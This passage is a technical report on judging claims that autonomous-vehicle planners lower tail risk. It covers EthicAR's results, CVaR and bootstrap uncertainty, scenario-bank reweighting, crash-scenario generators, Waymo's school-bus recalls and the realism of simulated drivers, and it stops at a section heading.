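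The standard mode is also a weak baseline. When Li and Okhrin added the ethical cost to the same simple planner as a fixed penalty, its risk to others fell by 60%, to 0.158. They call the standard mode's behaviour in one left turn unsuitable for an automated vehicle. A city is unlikely to be choosing between EthicAR and a planner that shouldn't be deployed, so the 82% figure is of little use in judging the choice it would face.

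In the November 2025 version, Li and Okhrin report a different main result, with 25–45% fewer conflicts across two benchmarks and five random seeds, and comfort measures staying within 5%. A conflict is an encounter in which a collision would follow within a set short time if nobody changed course or speed. Using five seeds means repeating the work from five random starting points, which guards against relying on one lucky run. They also matched the planners on task success, so a planner couldn't appear safer just because its car failed to arrive more often.

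The 82% and the 25–45% shouldn't appear in the same sentence as if they measured one thing. The August figure is a reduction in average risk score, and the November range is a reduction in the frequency of conflicts. (Some stored copies labelled as the November version contain the August text. The title is the easiest way to tell them apart.)

### Scoring a planner with its own formula

Both planners' main results use the same risk formula as their cost functions. A low score on new scenarios therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the formula measures danger correctly. Successful optimisation is still an achievement, since Li and Okhrin's reduced versions couldn't reliably meet the cost limit even in training.

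An error in the formula can even make a planner look safer when its true risk hasn't changed. Suppose a planner can choose among many trajectories that all have a true risk of 0.10, but the formula scores half of them 0.05 and the other half 0.15. A planner that ignores the score picks from both halves, so its measured risk averages 0.10. A planner that minimises the score always picks a trajectory scored 0.05, which halves its measured risk but leaves its true risk at 0.10. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

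EthicAR's formula counts no risk unless the predicted outlines overlap, so a car that passed every cyclist with ten centimetres to spare could have a perfect score. Readers couldn't detect such close passes from the score alone. There is no sign that EthicAR makes them, and it stayed well back in the cyclist scene.

A better test uses outcomes that don't depend on the formula:

| Outcome | Does it use the risk formula? | Result |
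|---|---|---|
| 100 highest risks, 2023 | Yes | Ethical planner best for third parties |
| Average risk, August 2025 | Yes | Ethical mode lowest for others |
| Summed harm, 2023 | Only for the severity of a collision | Ethical and selfish planners similar for third parties |
| Low time to collision with high risk, August 2025 | For half of the criterion | Three cases in ethical mode, most in standard mode |
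| Simulated crashes, August 2025 | No | Individual scenes only, no total |
| Conflicts, November 2025 | Not if time alone defines a conflict | 25–45% fewer |

Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept their current speed and path. At each time step, Li and Okhrin paired the shortest time to collision with the highest risk that the ego vehicle imposed on anyone. They marked a time step as undesirable if the time to collision was under 2 seconds and the risk was above 0.25. With the limit at 0.6, the ethical mode had only three undesirable time steps, and the selfish mode also had far fewer than the standard mode.

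This is encouraging but only partly independent evidence. A planner could reduce the count by lowering its risk scores without changing any time to collision. Time to collision is also measured only for other vehicles, so pedestrians and cyclists can enter the count only through the risk score. A simple count of moments when time to collision was under 2 seconds, with pedestrians and cyclists included, would have been a cleaner test.

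Time to collision can overstate danger or miss it. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) cites earlier research in which warnings based on this measure produced many false alarms, and thresholds meant to catch dangerous events also caught many safe ones. In Li and Okhrin's cyclist scene, the standard car's time to collision was infinite just before its close overtaking attempt, because the two paths no longer crossed.

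The crash results are harder to dispute. Li and Okhrin describe four scenes, which they chose because each poses an everyday ethical dilemma. The standard planner crashed in two of them, once into a vehicle merging from the right and once into a vehicle turning left across its path. EthicAR yielded both times, although it had right of way. In a third scene, the standard planner came within 0.4 seconds of a collision while turning left, with a risk score of 0.7. EthicAR had the lowest risk there too.

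These scenes show how EthicAR can prevent a crash, but not how often it does, because Li and Okhrin picked them. The August version gives no crash total for the 75 scenarios. It also omits arrival rates and travel times, which matter because a car that barely moves imposes very little risk. All the planners earned similar rewards during training, and those rewards depend partly on speed and progress. This suggests that EthicAR probably didn't become safer by barely moving, but test results would be better evidence than training rewards.

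The conflict counts from November are the strongest independent evidence for EthicAR, but they don't measure tail risk. Suppose a planner has 100 conflicts, five of them severe. If a new version eliminates 40 mild ones, conflicts fall by 40%, but all five severe ones remain.

### What 75 scenarios can show about a tail

EthicAR's main August results are averages, so they don't directly show the tail either. They do limit it. For any set of results with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

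$$\mu \;\leq\; \text{CVaR}_\beta \;\leq\; \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}.$$

For the worst 5%, the square root is about 4.36. Li and Okhrin don't define the numbers after the ± sign. If they are standard deviations of the individual results, the ethical mode's CVaR with a limit of 0.6 is at most 0.071 + 4.36 × 0.074, or about 0.394. The standard mode's CVaR is at least its average, 0.398. Under that assumption, the ethical mode must have had lower tail risk in this test by its own formula, however its results were distributed.

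We can't conclude this about the ethical and selfish modes, because their possible CVaR ranges overlap. With the same limit, the selfish mode's CVaR could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.40, and the ethical mode's from about 0.07 to 0.39.

All of this applies only to the 75 scenarios tested. A claim about other scenarios also has to allow for chance in which ones were included. The worst 5% amounts to 3.75 scenarios, so each one that counts in full has a weight of more than a quarter in the CVaR. Replacing one such result of 0.2 with a result of 0.9 would raise the CVaR by 0.19, more than twice EthicAR's average risk to others.

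Crash counts are just as uninformative at this size. Suppose a planner had no crashes in 75 independent scenarios. If its true crash rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{75}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/75} \approx 0.039.$$

The 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3.9%, or one crash in every 26 scenarios. Getting the bound below 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios without a crash. Comparing two planners also takes many scenarios. If one crashed in 4% of scenarios and the other in 2%, a test would need roughly 1,100 scenarios per planner to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, though running both on the same scenarios could reduce that number.

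### Putting an interval around CVaR

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate the uncertainty. From 75 results, software draws 75 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the CVaR of the new set. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these CVaRs.

Over 20 runs in the cyclist example, planners A and B had CVaRs of 35.5 and 8 for the worst 10%. The 95% bootstrap intervals overlap, at about 3 to 60 for A and 5.5 to 9 for B, so the gap between the two CVaRs doesn't settle which planner has the lower tail risk. A's interval is so wide because 36% of the resampled sets don't contain its one disastrous run, while others contain it two or more times.

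Even the upper end of that range is too low. The bootstrap only reuses losses that have already occurred, so it can't produce a CVaR above 60 for planner A, even if the next run could have a loss of 90.

Han and Zhu compared two versions of their robot planner on the same 30 simulated worlds. One succeeded in 80% of them and the other in 63%. The bootstrap interval for the difference ran from −3 to 37 percentage points, so they treated the advantage as suggestive rather than established. Tail risk is usually harder to estimate than a simple success rate because it depends on only a small part of the same data.

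Han and Zhu also prove a guarantee for estimated CVaR. For $N$ independent samples of a risk between 0 and $B$, and a single planned action, it takes this form with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\big|\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\beta - \text{CVaR}_\beta\big| \;\leq\; \frac{B}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The square root limits the likely gap between the sampled and true shares of results below any level. In the worst case, all of this error falls in the tail, and averaging over a tail that contains only 5% of cases multiplies it by 20.

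For 75 scenarios, a risk scale from 0 to 1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of 3.1 for the worst 5%. That is wider than the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. The corresponding margin for the ordinary average is 0.16. Reducing the margin for the worst 5% to 0.1 would take about 74,000 independent scenarios. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the guaranteed margin, because the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of risk.

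Any such interval should also account for random variation between training runs, because testing one trained planner on more scenarios can't show whether retraining would produce an equally safe one. The five seeds in the November study are therefore valuable, and the uneven August results for the selfish mode are a reason for caution.

### What more simulation can't fix

Han and Zhu state that their guarantee holds only relative to the model that generated the samples. The same is true of any interval calculated from simulator runs. The total error in an estimate of tail risk on the road has two possible sources:

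$$\big|\text{CVaR}_{\text{road}} - \widehat{\text{CVaR}}\big| \;\leq\; \big|\text{CVaR}_{\text{road}} - \text{CVaR}_{\text{sim}}\big| + \big|\text{CVaR}_{\text{sim}} - \widehat{\text{CVaR}}\big|$$

More simulator runs reduce sampling error, but they don't change the reality gap, which is the difference between tail risk in the simulator and on real streets.

A small omission from the simulator can create a large gap between the simulated and real CVaR. In the cyclist example, a simulator without impatient drivers gives planner B a CVaR of 8, with a very narrow interval if there are enough runs. If an impatient driver swings out around the car in one of every 20 runs on the street, the real CVaR is 48.5.

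Repeating old scenarios with small changes has a similar limit. Running each of the 75 scenarios 1,000 times could show how sensitive a planner is to small changes in each one. But the 75,000 results would still come from 75 situations, so an interval that treated them as independent samples of city traffic would be far too narrow.

### A checklist for claims of lower tail risk

- Does the claim give a tail measure, the share of cases it covers and the number of cases in that share? A lower average or a lower conflict rate is not enough.
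- Is there an outcome that the planner's own formula didn't produce? A total of simulated crashes is a good start, especially with the severity of each.
- Is the comparison planner one that somebody might actually deploy? For a claim about ethics, there should also be a selfish planner that the developers tuned just as carefully.
- Did the planners complete the same trips in about the same time?
- Are there separate results for pedestrians and cyclists, and did any group become less safe while the total improved?
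- Is there an interval for the difference between the planners, and does it cover both the choice of scenarios and repeated training?
- Did the researchers fix the cost limit, the risk threshold and the share of worst cases before looking at the test results?
- What traffic do the scenarios represent? If half of them are handmade emergencies, the worst 5% of the test is not the worst 5% of driving.

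## Checking whether the scenario bank matches real traffic

A simulator could reproduce every single encounter perfectly and still give the wrong overall risk, because a scenario bank may contain a different mix of situations from the street. To separate the two problems, write street risk as a sum over types of situation, such as following a cyclist or turning left across oncoming traffic:

$$R_{\text{street}} = \sum_s P(s)\,R(s)$$

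$P(s)$ is the share of street encounters that belong to type $s$, and $R(s)$ is the planner's risk in an encounter of that type. Simulator runs estimate $R(s)$. A plain average over the bank weights these risks by $q(s)$, the share of the bank's scenarios that belong to type $s$, instead of $P(s)$, and $q(s)$ depends on how the bank was filled.

### How the mix can reverse a ranking

Suppose situation X is following a cyclist, and situation Y is a left turn in which a hesitant car can get stuck in the middle of the junction. Planner B is the more cautious of two planners, which helps in X and hurts in Y. These invented figures are the percentages of encounters that become conflicts:

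| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation X | 2% | 1% |
| Situation Y | 1% | 3% |
| Bank with 80% X and 20% Y | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Street with 20% X and 80% Y | 1.2% | 2.6% |

B looks safer in the scenario bank but has more than twice as many conflicts on the street, even though each planner behaves the same way in both settings. B is safer overall only where X makes up more than two-thirds of encounters.

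This reversal can happen only if each planner has fewer conflicts than the other in one type of situation. If B had fewer conflicts in both X and Y, the mix of the two would affect only the size of B's advantage. Results for each type of situation are therefore worth publishing even when nobody knows how often each type occurs on real streets.

Tail measures also depend on the mix of scenarios. In the earlier example with 20 runs behind a cyclist, planner A's worst loss was 60 and planner B's was 9. Suppose both losses came from the same rare event, a van door opening in front of the cyclist, which made up one run, or 5% of the test. Calculating CVaR for a different mix means sorting the runs by loss and adding up their street shares, starting with the worst, until they reach 10%.

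| Share of encounters with a van door | CVaR, planner A | CVaR, planner B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.9 | 6.8 | 47% |
| 5% | 35.5 | 8 | 77% |
| 10% | 60 | 9 | 85% |

B has the lower tail risk in every row, so the direction of the result holds. But the reduction ranges from 47% to 85% depending on how often van doors open, which simulation can't determine.

### How developers fill a bank

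Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that developers write scenarios by hand, generate them from parameter ranges, or reconstruct them from driving logs and crash reports. Developers also use adversarial search, in which software changes other road users' movements until the ego vehicle is in danger. Each source distorts the scenario frequencies differently.

Recorded driving comes closest to matching how often situations occur on real streets, at least for common situations. But the proportions depend on where and when the recording cars drove, and which data the researchers kept. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, used data from two Michigan projects, one of which had recorded 34.9 million miles of driving. They kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second, on dry roads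 in daylight. That was reasonable for a highway demonstration, but rain, darkness and city streets have a frequency of zero in the resulting data.

Crash reports contain the severe events that recordings lack. However, they omit all the encounters that ended safely, so a situation's share of crashes isn't its share of traffic:

$$\text{share of crashes}(s) = \frac{P(s)\,R_{\text{human}}(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s')\,R_{\text{human}}(s')}$$

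If human drivers are ten times as likely to crash in an encounter of type X as in one of type Y, then on a street where 20% of encounters are type X, X would account for 2/(2 + 0.8), or 71%, of crashes. A bank that matched the crash reports would therefore be 71% X, and B would look slightly safer than A in that bank (1.6% against 1.7%), even though A is much safer on the street. Crash reports also contain little about situations that people handle easily but software may not, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

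A list of scenarios written by experts can include dangers too rare to appear in any recording, but it doesn't include how often each scenario happens in real traffic. If a routine merge and a child running after a ball each get one entry, a plain average gives them equal weight, as if they were equally common.

Adversarial search finds faults efficiently, but the number of failures it finds depends on how thorough the search is and which planner it targets. If developers search for ways to make planner A crash, they get a bank of scenarios that exploit A's particular weaknesses. Planner B will probably do better on that bank even if it has just as many weaknesses. For a fair comparison, developers would need to search against both planners or use a bank built without testing either.

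### Reweighting the results

If the bank has the wrong mix, importance sampling can correct the average without any new simulation. Each result gets a weight equal to the situation's street share divided by its bank share:

$$\widehat{R}_{\text{street}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,L_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the situation in run $i$, and $L_i$ is the run's loss (1 for a conflict, 0 otherwise). In the example, X has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and Y has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Suppose 1,000 runs contain 800 of X and 200 of Y. Planner A has 16 conflicts in X and 2 in Y, so its weighted total is 16 × 0.25 + 2 × 4 = 12, or 1.2%. Planner B has 8 conflicts in X and 6 in Y, so its weighted total is 8 × 0.25 + 6 × 4 = 26, or 2.6%. Both weighted rates match the street rates.

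The correction makes the estimate less precise. One more conflict in Y would raise A's estimate from 1.2% to 1.6%, because it counts as four. A common rule of thumb calculates the equivalent number of unweighted runs by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that rule, these 1,000 runs give only about as much precision as 308 runs with the street's own mix.

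Reweighting also requires a reliable $P(s)$, which has to come from counting encounters on the streets in question. A count from another city, or from daytime traffic alone, may replace one wrong mix with another. Reweighting doesn't change the simulator's $R(s)$, so it can't correct for people in the simulator reacting unrealistically within a scenario.

Reweighting cannot account for a situation that is missing from the bank. Calculating its weight would require dividing by zero, but no error appears because there is no run of that type to weight, so the estimate omits the situation. Suppose that 5% of street encounters are of a third type, Z, in which planner A has conflicts 40% of the time and planner B 1% of the time. If X and Y keep their proportions in the other 95%, A's true conflict rate is 3.1% and B's is 2.5%. The reweighted estimates still favor A, at 1.2% compared with 2.6% for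 B.

Even without knowing anything about Z, one can work out how common it must be to threaten the result. In the worst case for A, it has a conflict in every encounter of type Z, and B has none. If $m$ is the share of street encounters missing from the bank, A is certain to stay ahead only if

$$1.2\,(1-m) + 100\,m < 2.6\,(1-m),$$

which means that $m$ must be below about 1.4%. This is a very pessimistic test, but it gives a city a number to aim for: the closer two planners are, the less street traffic the bank can afford to miss.

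### Making rare crashes common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling can also make testing faster. Testers simulate dangerous behaviour much more often than it occurs, so they see many crashes, and then weight each one down to correct for this. But a traffic scene has many variables, and when testers change the probability of all of them, a run's weight is the product of many ratios. Fifty ratios of 1.2 multiply to about 9,100, while fifty ratios of 0.8 multiply to about 0.00001, so a few runs can dominate the result.

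Feng and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by changing only the few variables that matter most. Most simulated vehicles behave as in the recordings, but at selected moments one makes a dangerous move more often than real drivers do. They justify this partly with US statistics for 2018, when about 91.5% of fatal motor vehicle injuries occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

Feng, Sun and colleagues next trained the surrounding vehicles with a neural network, as they describe in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Dangerous moments were rare in training, as they were for EthicAR, so the team discarded the uneventful moments and joined the critical ones together. In one training task, this removed 99.3% of all time steps.

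In the main simulation, each test covered 400 metres of a two-lane highway. The car under test crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in natural traffic and about once in 310 in the trained traffic, so each crash in trained traffic counted on average as about 1/20,000 of a crash. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in natural traffic and about 91,000 in trained traffic. A second vehicle model needed about a thousandth as many tests in trained traffic as in natural traffic, without any retraining of the traffic. If the trained traffic suited only one of two planners being compared, the result for the other would be much less certain.

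This work is a major advance in test efficiency, and the statistical correction is sound. But Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" as having the same expected result as their simulation of natural traffic. They argue that this also represents real-world safety because they built the simulation entirely from naturalistic driving data. That holds only as far as the data cover the streets in question and the model reproduces their traffic. If the modelled traffic omits a situation that occurs there, speeding up the test does not correct the resulting error. They also ran a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. This made the test more realistic, but the mix of traffic still came from the model.

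### Generators that imitate real crashes

Recent crash generators try to produce the right mix of crashes in the first place. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, present a system called CrashSim, which turns ordinary recordings into crashes and near-crashes in three steps:

1. A model that reads images and text studies an overhead view of the scene. Using national statistics on crash types, it picks a nearby vehicle that might plausibly cause a crash.
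2. The system looks for a similar case in a library of real crashes and near-crashes, and takes the pattern of movement from it.
3. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into trajectories, generates new traffic that follows this pattern on the recorded road.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to make more than 4,000 scenarios, starting from a public collection of 1,000 urban scenes, each 20 seconds long. To measure how well the generated crash types match real ones, they calculated the total variation distance over five broad categories:

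$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \lvert p(s) - q(s)\rvert$$

The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. In the example with situations X and Y, the distance between the bank and the street is 0.6, because 60% of the bank's scenarios would have to change type to match the street. CrashSim's distance from real crash statistics was 0.093, compared with 0.281 without the model that reads the scene. For 16 narrower crash types, Peng and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is also 0 for a perfect match. The divergence was 0.078 for the full system and 0.185 without the scene-reading model.

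Total variation also limits how far a wrong mix can move a planner's overall risk:

$$\lvert R_p - R_q\rvert \;\leq\; \text{TV}(p,q)\,\big(\max_s R(s) - \min_s R(s)\big)$$

Suppose a planner crashes in 10% of scenarios in its best category and 60% in its worst. With a distance of 0.093, the wrong mix of scenarios could change its overall crash rate by up to 4.7 percentage points. An error of that size matters little unless the planners being compared have similar crash rates. The bound doesn't account for differences within a category. Two banks can have the same share of intersection crashes while one contains mostly wide, quiet intersections and the other mostly narrow, busy ones.

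The remaining mismatch comes partly from the source recordings. Lane-change crashes are too common in CrashSim's output, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the many interactions between vehicles in adjacent lanes in the original scenes. Emergency braking or swerving also takes up less of the generated crash sequence (22%) than of the real one (32%).

For a city, however, CrashSim's main limitation is that it is designed to match the mix of human crashes. As the example with 71% X shows, even a perfect copy of that mix can rank two planners in the wrong order for everyday traffic. CrashSim also generates only vehicle movements, so its scenarios can't determine how a planner treats pedestrians.

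Generated scenarios are still useful for finding weaknesses. Peng and colleagues ran five planners on the original recordings and on the generated set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst planner was 0.08 on the recordings and 0.58 on the generated set. The larger gap isn't an estimate of the difference on real streets, where most driving resembles the original recordings.

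Other generators don't aim to match real frequencies. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) puts a vehicle from a recorded scene onto a collision course and generates realistic camera images of the result, mainly for training. It excludes most rear-end encounters because they often don't require the ego vehicle to evade, although rear-end crashes are among the most common on real roads. The software also replaces any vehicle it can't draw convincingly because the recording cameras never captured it from the necessary angle. Of the 100 scenarios used for training, 75 were head-on encounters.

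After this training, one planner's collision rate on a separate test of staged emergencies fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, a relative reduction of 46.5%, while another planner improved only modestly. The first planner's result is impressive evidence about emergencies of that kind. Estimating the reduction in street crashes would require knowing how often each kind of emergency occurs and how the planner performs in ordinary traffic, which makes up nearly all other driving.

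### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Some gaps in a bank are easy to measure. If testers record a random sample of street encounters and sort them by type, they can count how many belong to types that the bank doesn't contain. But the sample will have gaps of its own. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, measures these from the types that appear exactly once:

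$$\text{unseen share} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of encounters in the sample, and $n_1$ is the number of types that appear once. Suppose that 200 encounters look like this:

| Type of encounter | Count |
|---|---|
| Following a car | 96 |
| Turning across traffic | 50 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 30 |
| Following a cyclist | 16 |
| Van blocking the lane | 3 |
| Horse rider, mattress in the road, funeral procession, flooded lane, officer directing traffic | 1 each |

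Five types appear only once, so the estimated share of future encounters whose type isn't in the table is 5/200, or 2.5%.

This works because each encounter in the sample can be treated as the "next" one after the other 199. Its type would be new if none of the others shared it, which is true for 5 of the 200 encounters, or 2.5%.

In the comparison of planners A and B, A's lead was certain only if the bank missed less than 1.4% of street encounters. Even a bank containing every type in this table would probably miss more than that. More data would help, partly because a count of five is too small to give a precise estimate. The true unseen share could easily be below 1% or close to 5%.

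The estimate depends on how finely testers divide scenarios into types. If they split "following a cyclist" by weather, road width and time of day, many more types will appear only once, and the unseen share will rise. Both divisions are valid, but a coarse one can hide important differences in risk. Testers should choose the types before looking at the results and make them narrow enough that a planner's risk is fairly steady within each type.

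The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that future encounters come from the same traffic as the sample, so two hundred encounters from a dry summer can't show how often snow will cause something new. The estimate doesn't apply to a handmade or adversarial bank, where a type may appear once only because an engineer wrote it once. It also measures how often unseen situations occur, not how dangerous they are, and situations that make up 0.1% of encounters can matter a great deal for tail risk.

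A large fleet regularly encounters very rare situations. Waymo's driverless cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025), a document from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a situation that arises once in a million miles about twice a week.

### Stopped school buses

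Waymo had simulated about 15 billion miles by early 2021, according to the 2021 study by Feng and colleagues, but its fleet has since mishandled a situation that any expert list would include. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Atlanta in 2025 stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to students who were getting off.

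According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly classified themselves as blocking it and drove on. Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through fleet monitoring. It sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

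Waymo attributes the failure to a change in one part of the software that affected how an older feature behaved. The recall report doesn't state that Waymo's tests lacked stopped school buses. The tests may have lacked them, or they may have included them without the details that triggered the error. In either case, $R(s)$ for stopped school buses rose when the software changed, so a result from the previous version no longer applied.

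The violations continued after the fix. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) cites the Austin school district's count of 20 citations by 1 December. By mid-January the district's count of violations had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These totals may include cases with other causes, so they aren't directly comparable with the 12 in Waymo's filing.

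A later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A simulation of the planner alone could include the same bus, street and lights and still miss this failure, because the failure depended on the remote worker's answer.

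Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the Austin school district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

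Waymo cars have entered closed roads in clusters. On 19 April 2026, five drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways, and on 18 May seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes these events to a failure to recognise the zones, too much priority on avoiding other hazards, or both. Because cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, a formula that treats the 12 events as independent will make an estimated frequency look more certain than it is.

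Waymo's first response to flooding was to reduce how often its cars encounter it rather than change the planner. On 20 April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit, one of its cars detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy, which keeps the cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This lowers $P(s)$ for flooded roads and leaves $R(s)$ unchanged. It is a sensible way to protect people until engineers have a permanent fix, but it also changes the mix of situations the fleet meets, so a comparison of planners weighted for the old routes would need new weights.

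## Checking whether simulated road users behave like real ones

A scenario bank with the right mix of situations still gives the wrong risk estimate if its simulated road users don't behave like real ones. For example, the safety of hanging back behind a cyclist depends on what the driver behind does, so the estimate depends on how the simulator models that driver.

### Three ways to simulate a driver

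Log replay needs only a recording, and every road user repeats its recorded movements exactly. The pedestrians and cyclists in EthicAR's tests probably moved this way, since the planner took its predictions for them from their recorded paths. Li and Okhrin don't state whether the other cars reacted, and the simulator they used, MetaDrive, supports both replayed and reactive cars.

A rule-based model calculates each driver's next move from a formula. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, published in 2000 to reproduce the flow of traffic. It sets a driver's acceleration from the speed $v$, the gap to the car ahead $s$, and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

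$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's preferred speed, $s_0$ the smallest acceptable gap, $T$ the preferred time gap, and $b$ a comfortable deceleration. When the gap $s$ falls below the desired gap $s^*$, the last term dominates and the driver brakes. Suppose a driver at 10 m/s is 8 metres behind a car that has slowed to 6 m/s. With $v_0 = 14$ m/s, $s_0 = 2$ m, $T = 0.8$ s, $a_{\max} = 1.5$ m/s² and $b = 2$ m/s², the model brakes at 9.8 m/s², which is about the limit for tyres on dry asphalt. The formula leaves out reaction time and distractions such as phones.

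A learned model is a neural network trained on recordings of human traffic. It takes the map and all road users' recent movements and produces a range of likely next movements, from which the simulator picks one. The simulated drivers respond to the ego vehicle much as people in the recordings responded to cars in similar positions, but their responses to positions that rarely occurred in the recordings are unpredictable.

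### One braking car, four drivers behind it

Suppose the ego vehicle and the car behind it are both travelling at 10 m/s, 10 metres apart. A cyclist swerves, and the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after 12.5 metres, although nobody braked in the original recording.

| Driver behind | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | None | Crash after 2.2 seconds, at a relative speed of 8.9 m/s |
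| Attentive person | Brakes at 5 m/s² after 1 second | Stops 2.5 metres short |
| Overly polite model | Brakes at 5 m/s² immediately | Stops 12.5 metres short |
| Distracted person | Brakes at 5 m/s² after 2 seconds | Crash after 2.3 seconds, at a relative speed of 7.7 m/s |

If one real driver in 100 is distracted, this braking manoeuvre causes a crash 1% of the time. The simulated crash rate is 100% with log replay and 0% with the polite model. When two planners are compared, log replay therefore makes the one that brakes more often look too dangerous, while the polite model leaves out the crash risk from its braking.

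Testers sometimes deal with false crashes by ignoring every collision in which another car rear-ends the ego vehicle. This also discards rear-end collisions that could happen on real streets, which may be the main drawback of a planner's caution.

Log replay can also make a cautious planner look too good. A recorded driver who slowed down to let somebody merge will slow down again in the replay, even if the ego vehicle has given no reason to. Recorded drivers also can't lose patience with a hesitant ego vehicle, because they don't react to it. The false rear-end crashes make the same planner look worse, and I see no general reason why the two errors should cancel.

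| Model | Reaction to the ego vehicle | Likely error in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | None | Adds crashes when the ego vehicle slows down, and leaves out impatience |
| Rule-based | Immediate and nearly always correct | Leaves out crashes caused by human error |
| Learned | Like a typical driver in the recordings | Rare reactions are unreliable, and some crashes are artefacts |

### What a realism score measures

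The best-known public test of simulated road users is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the task. For each scene, a model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and generates multiple versions of the next 8 seconds for up to 128 road users. The scoring software estimates how probable the real outcome was, given the generated futures, on features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and time to collision, and combines the results into a single score between 0 and 1.

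| Model | Score, 2025 challenge |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.3985 |
| Lu and colleagues' own model | 0.7145 |
| Best model they list | 0.7855 |
| The real recording itself | 0.8330 |

The best model's score is 89% of the way from the constant-velocity score to the real recording's score. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the benchmark. The organisers change the scoring every year, so SUMO's score is only roughly comparable with those in the table.

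These scores are good, and learned traffic is clearly more lifelike than the alternatives, but the score is an average over ordinary traffic. If a model matched the real recordings in 99.9% of scenes and behaved absurdly in the rest, scoring zero, its overall score would fall only from 0.8330 to 0.8322. Nobody would notice that drop on a leaderboard, but one absurd scene in 1,000 could dominate an estimate of tail risk.

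*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that the realism score gives collisions extra weight, but a high score doesn't guarantee a realistic collision rate. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a model that imitates 52 days of human driving with simulated drivers that learned mostly by practising against each other. The imitation model had the higher realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, but it collided more often and completed fewer trips.

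Lu and colleagues' model scores lower than the leaders, but testers can adjust each simulated road user's driving style, which matters more here. For example, they can make a road user keep a larger distance from others. A tester could compare the same planners with patient and then impatient drivers behind them and see whether the ranking holds. Such controls need checking, because in an early version of the model, a setting meant to discourage high speeds worked mainly by making 76% of the adjusted road users stand still.

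### Matching the crash rate

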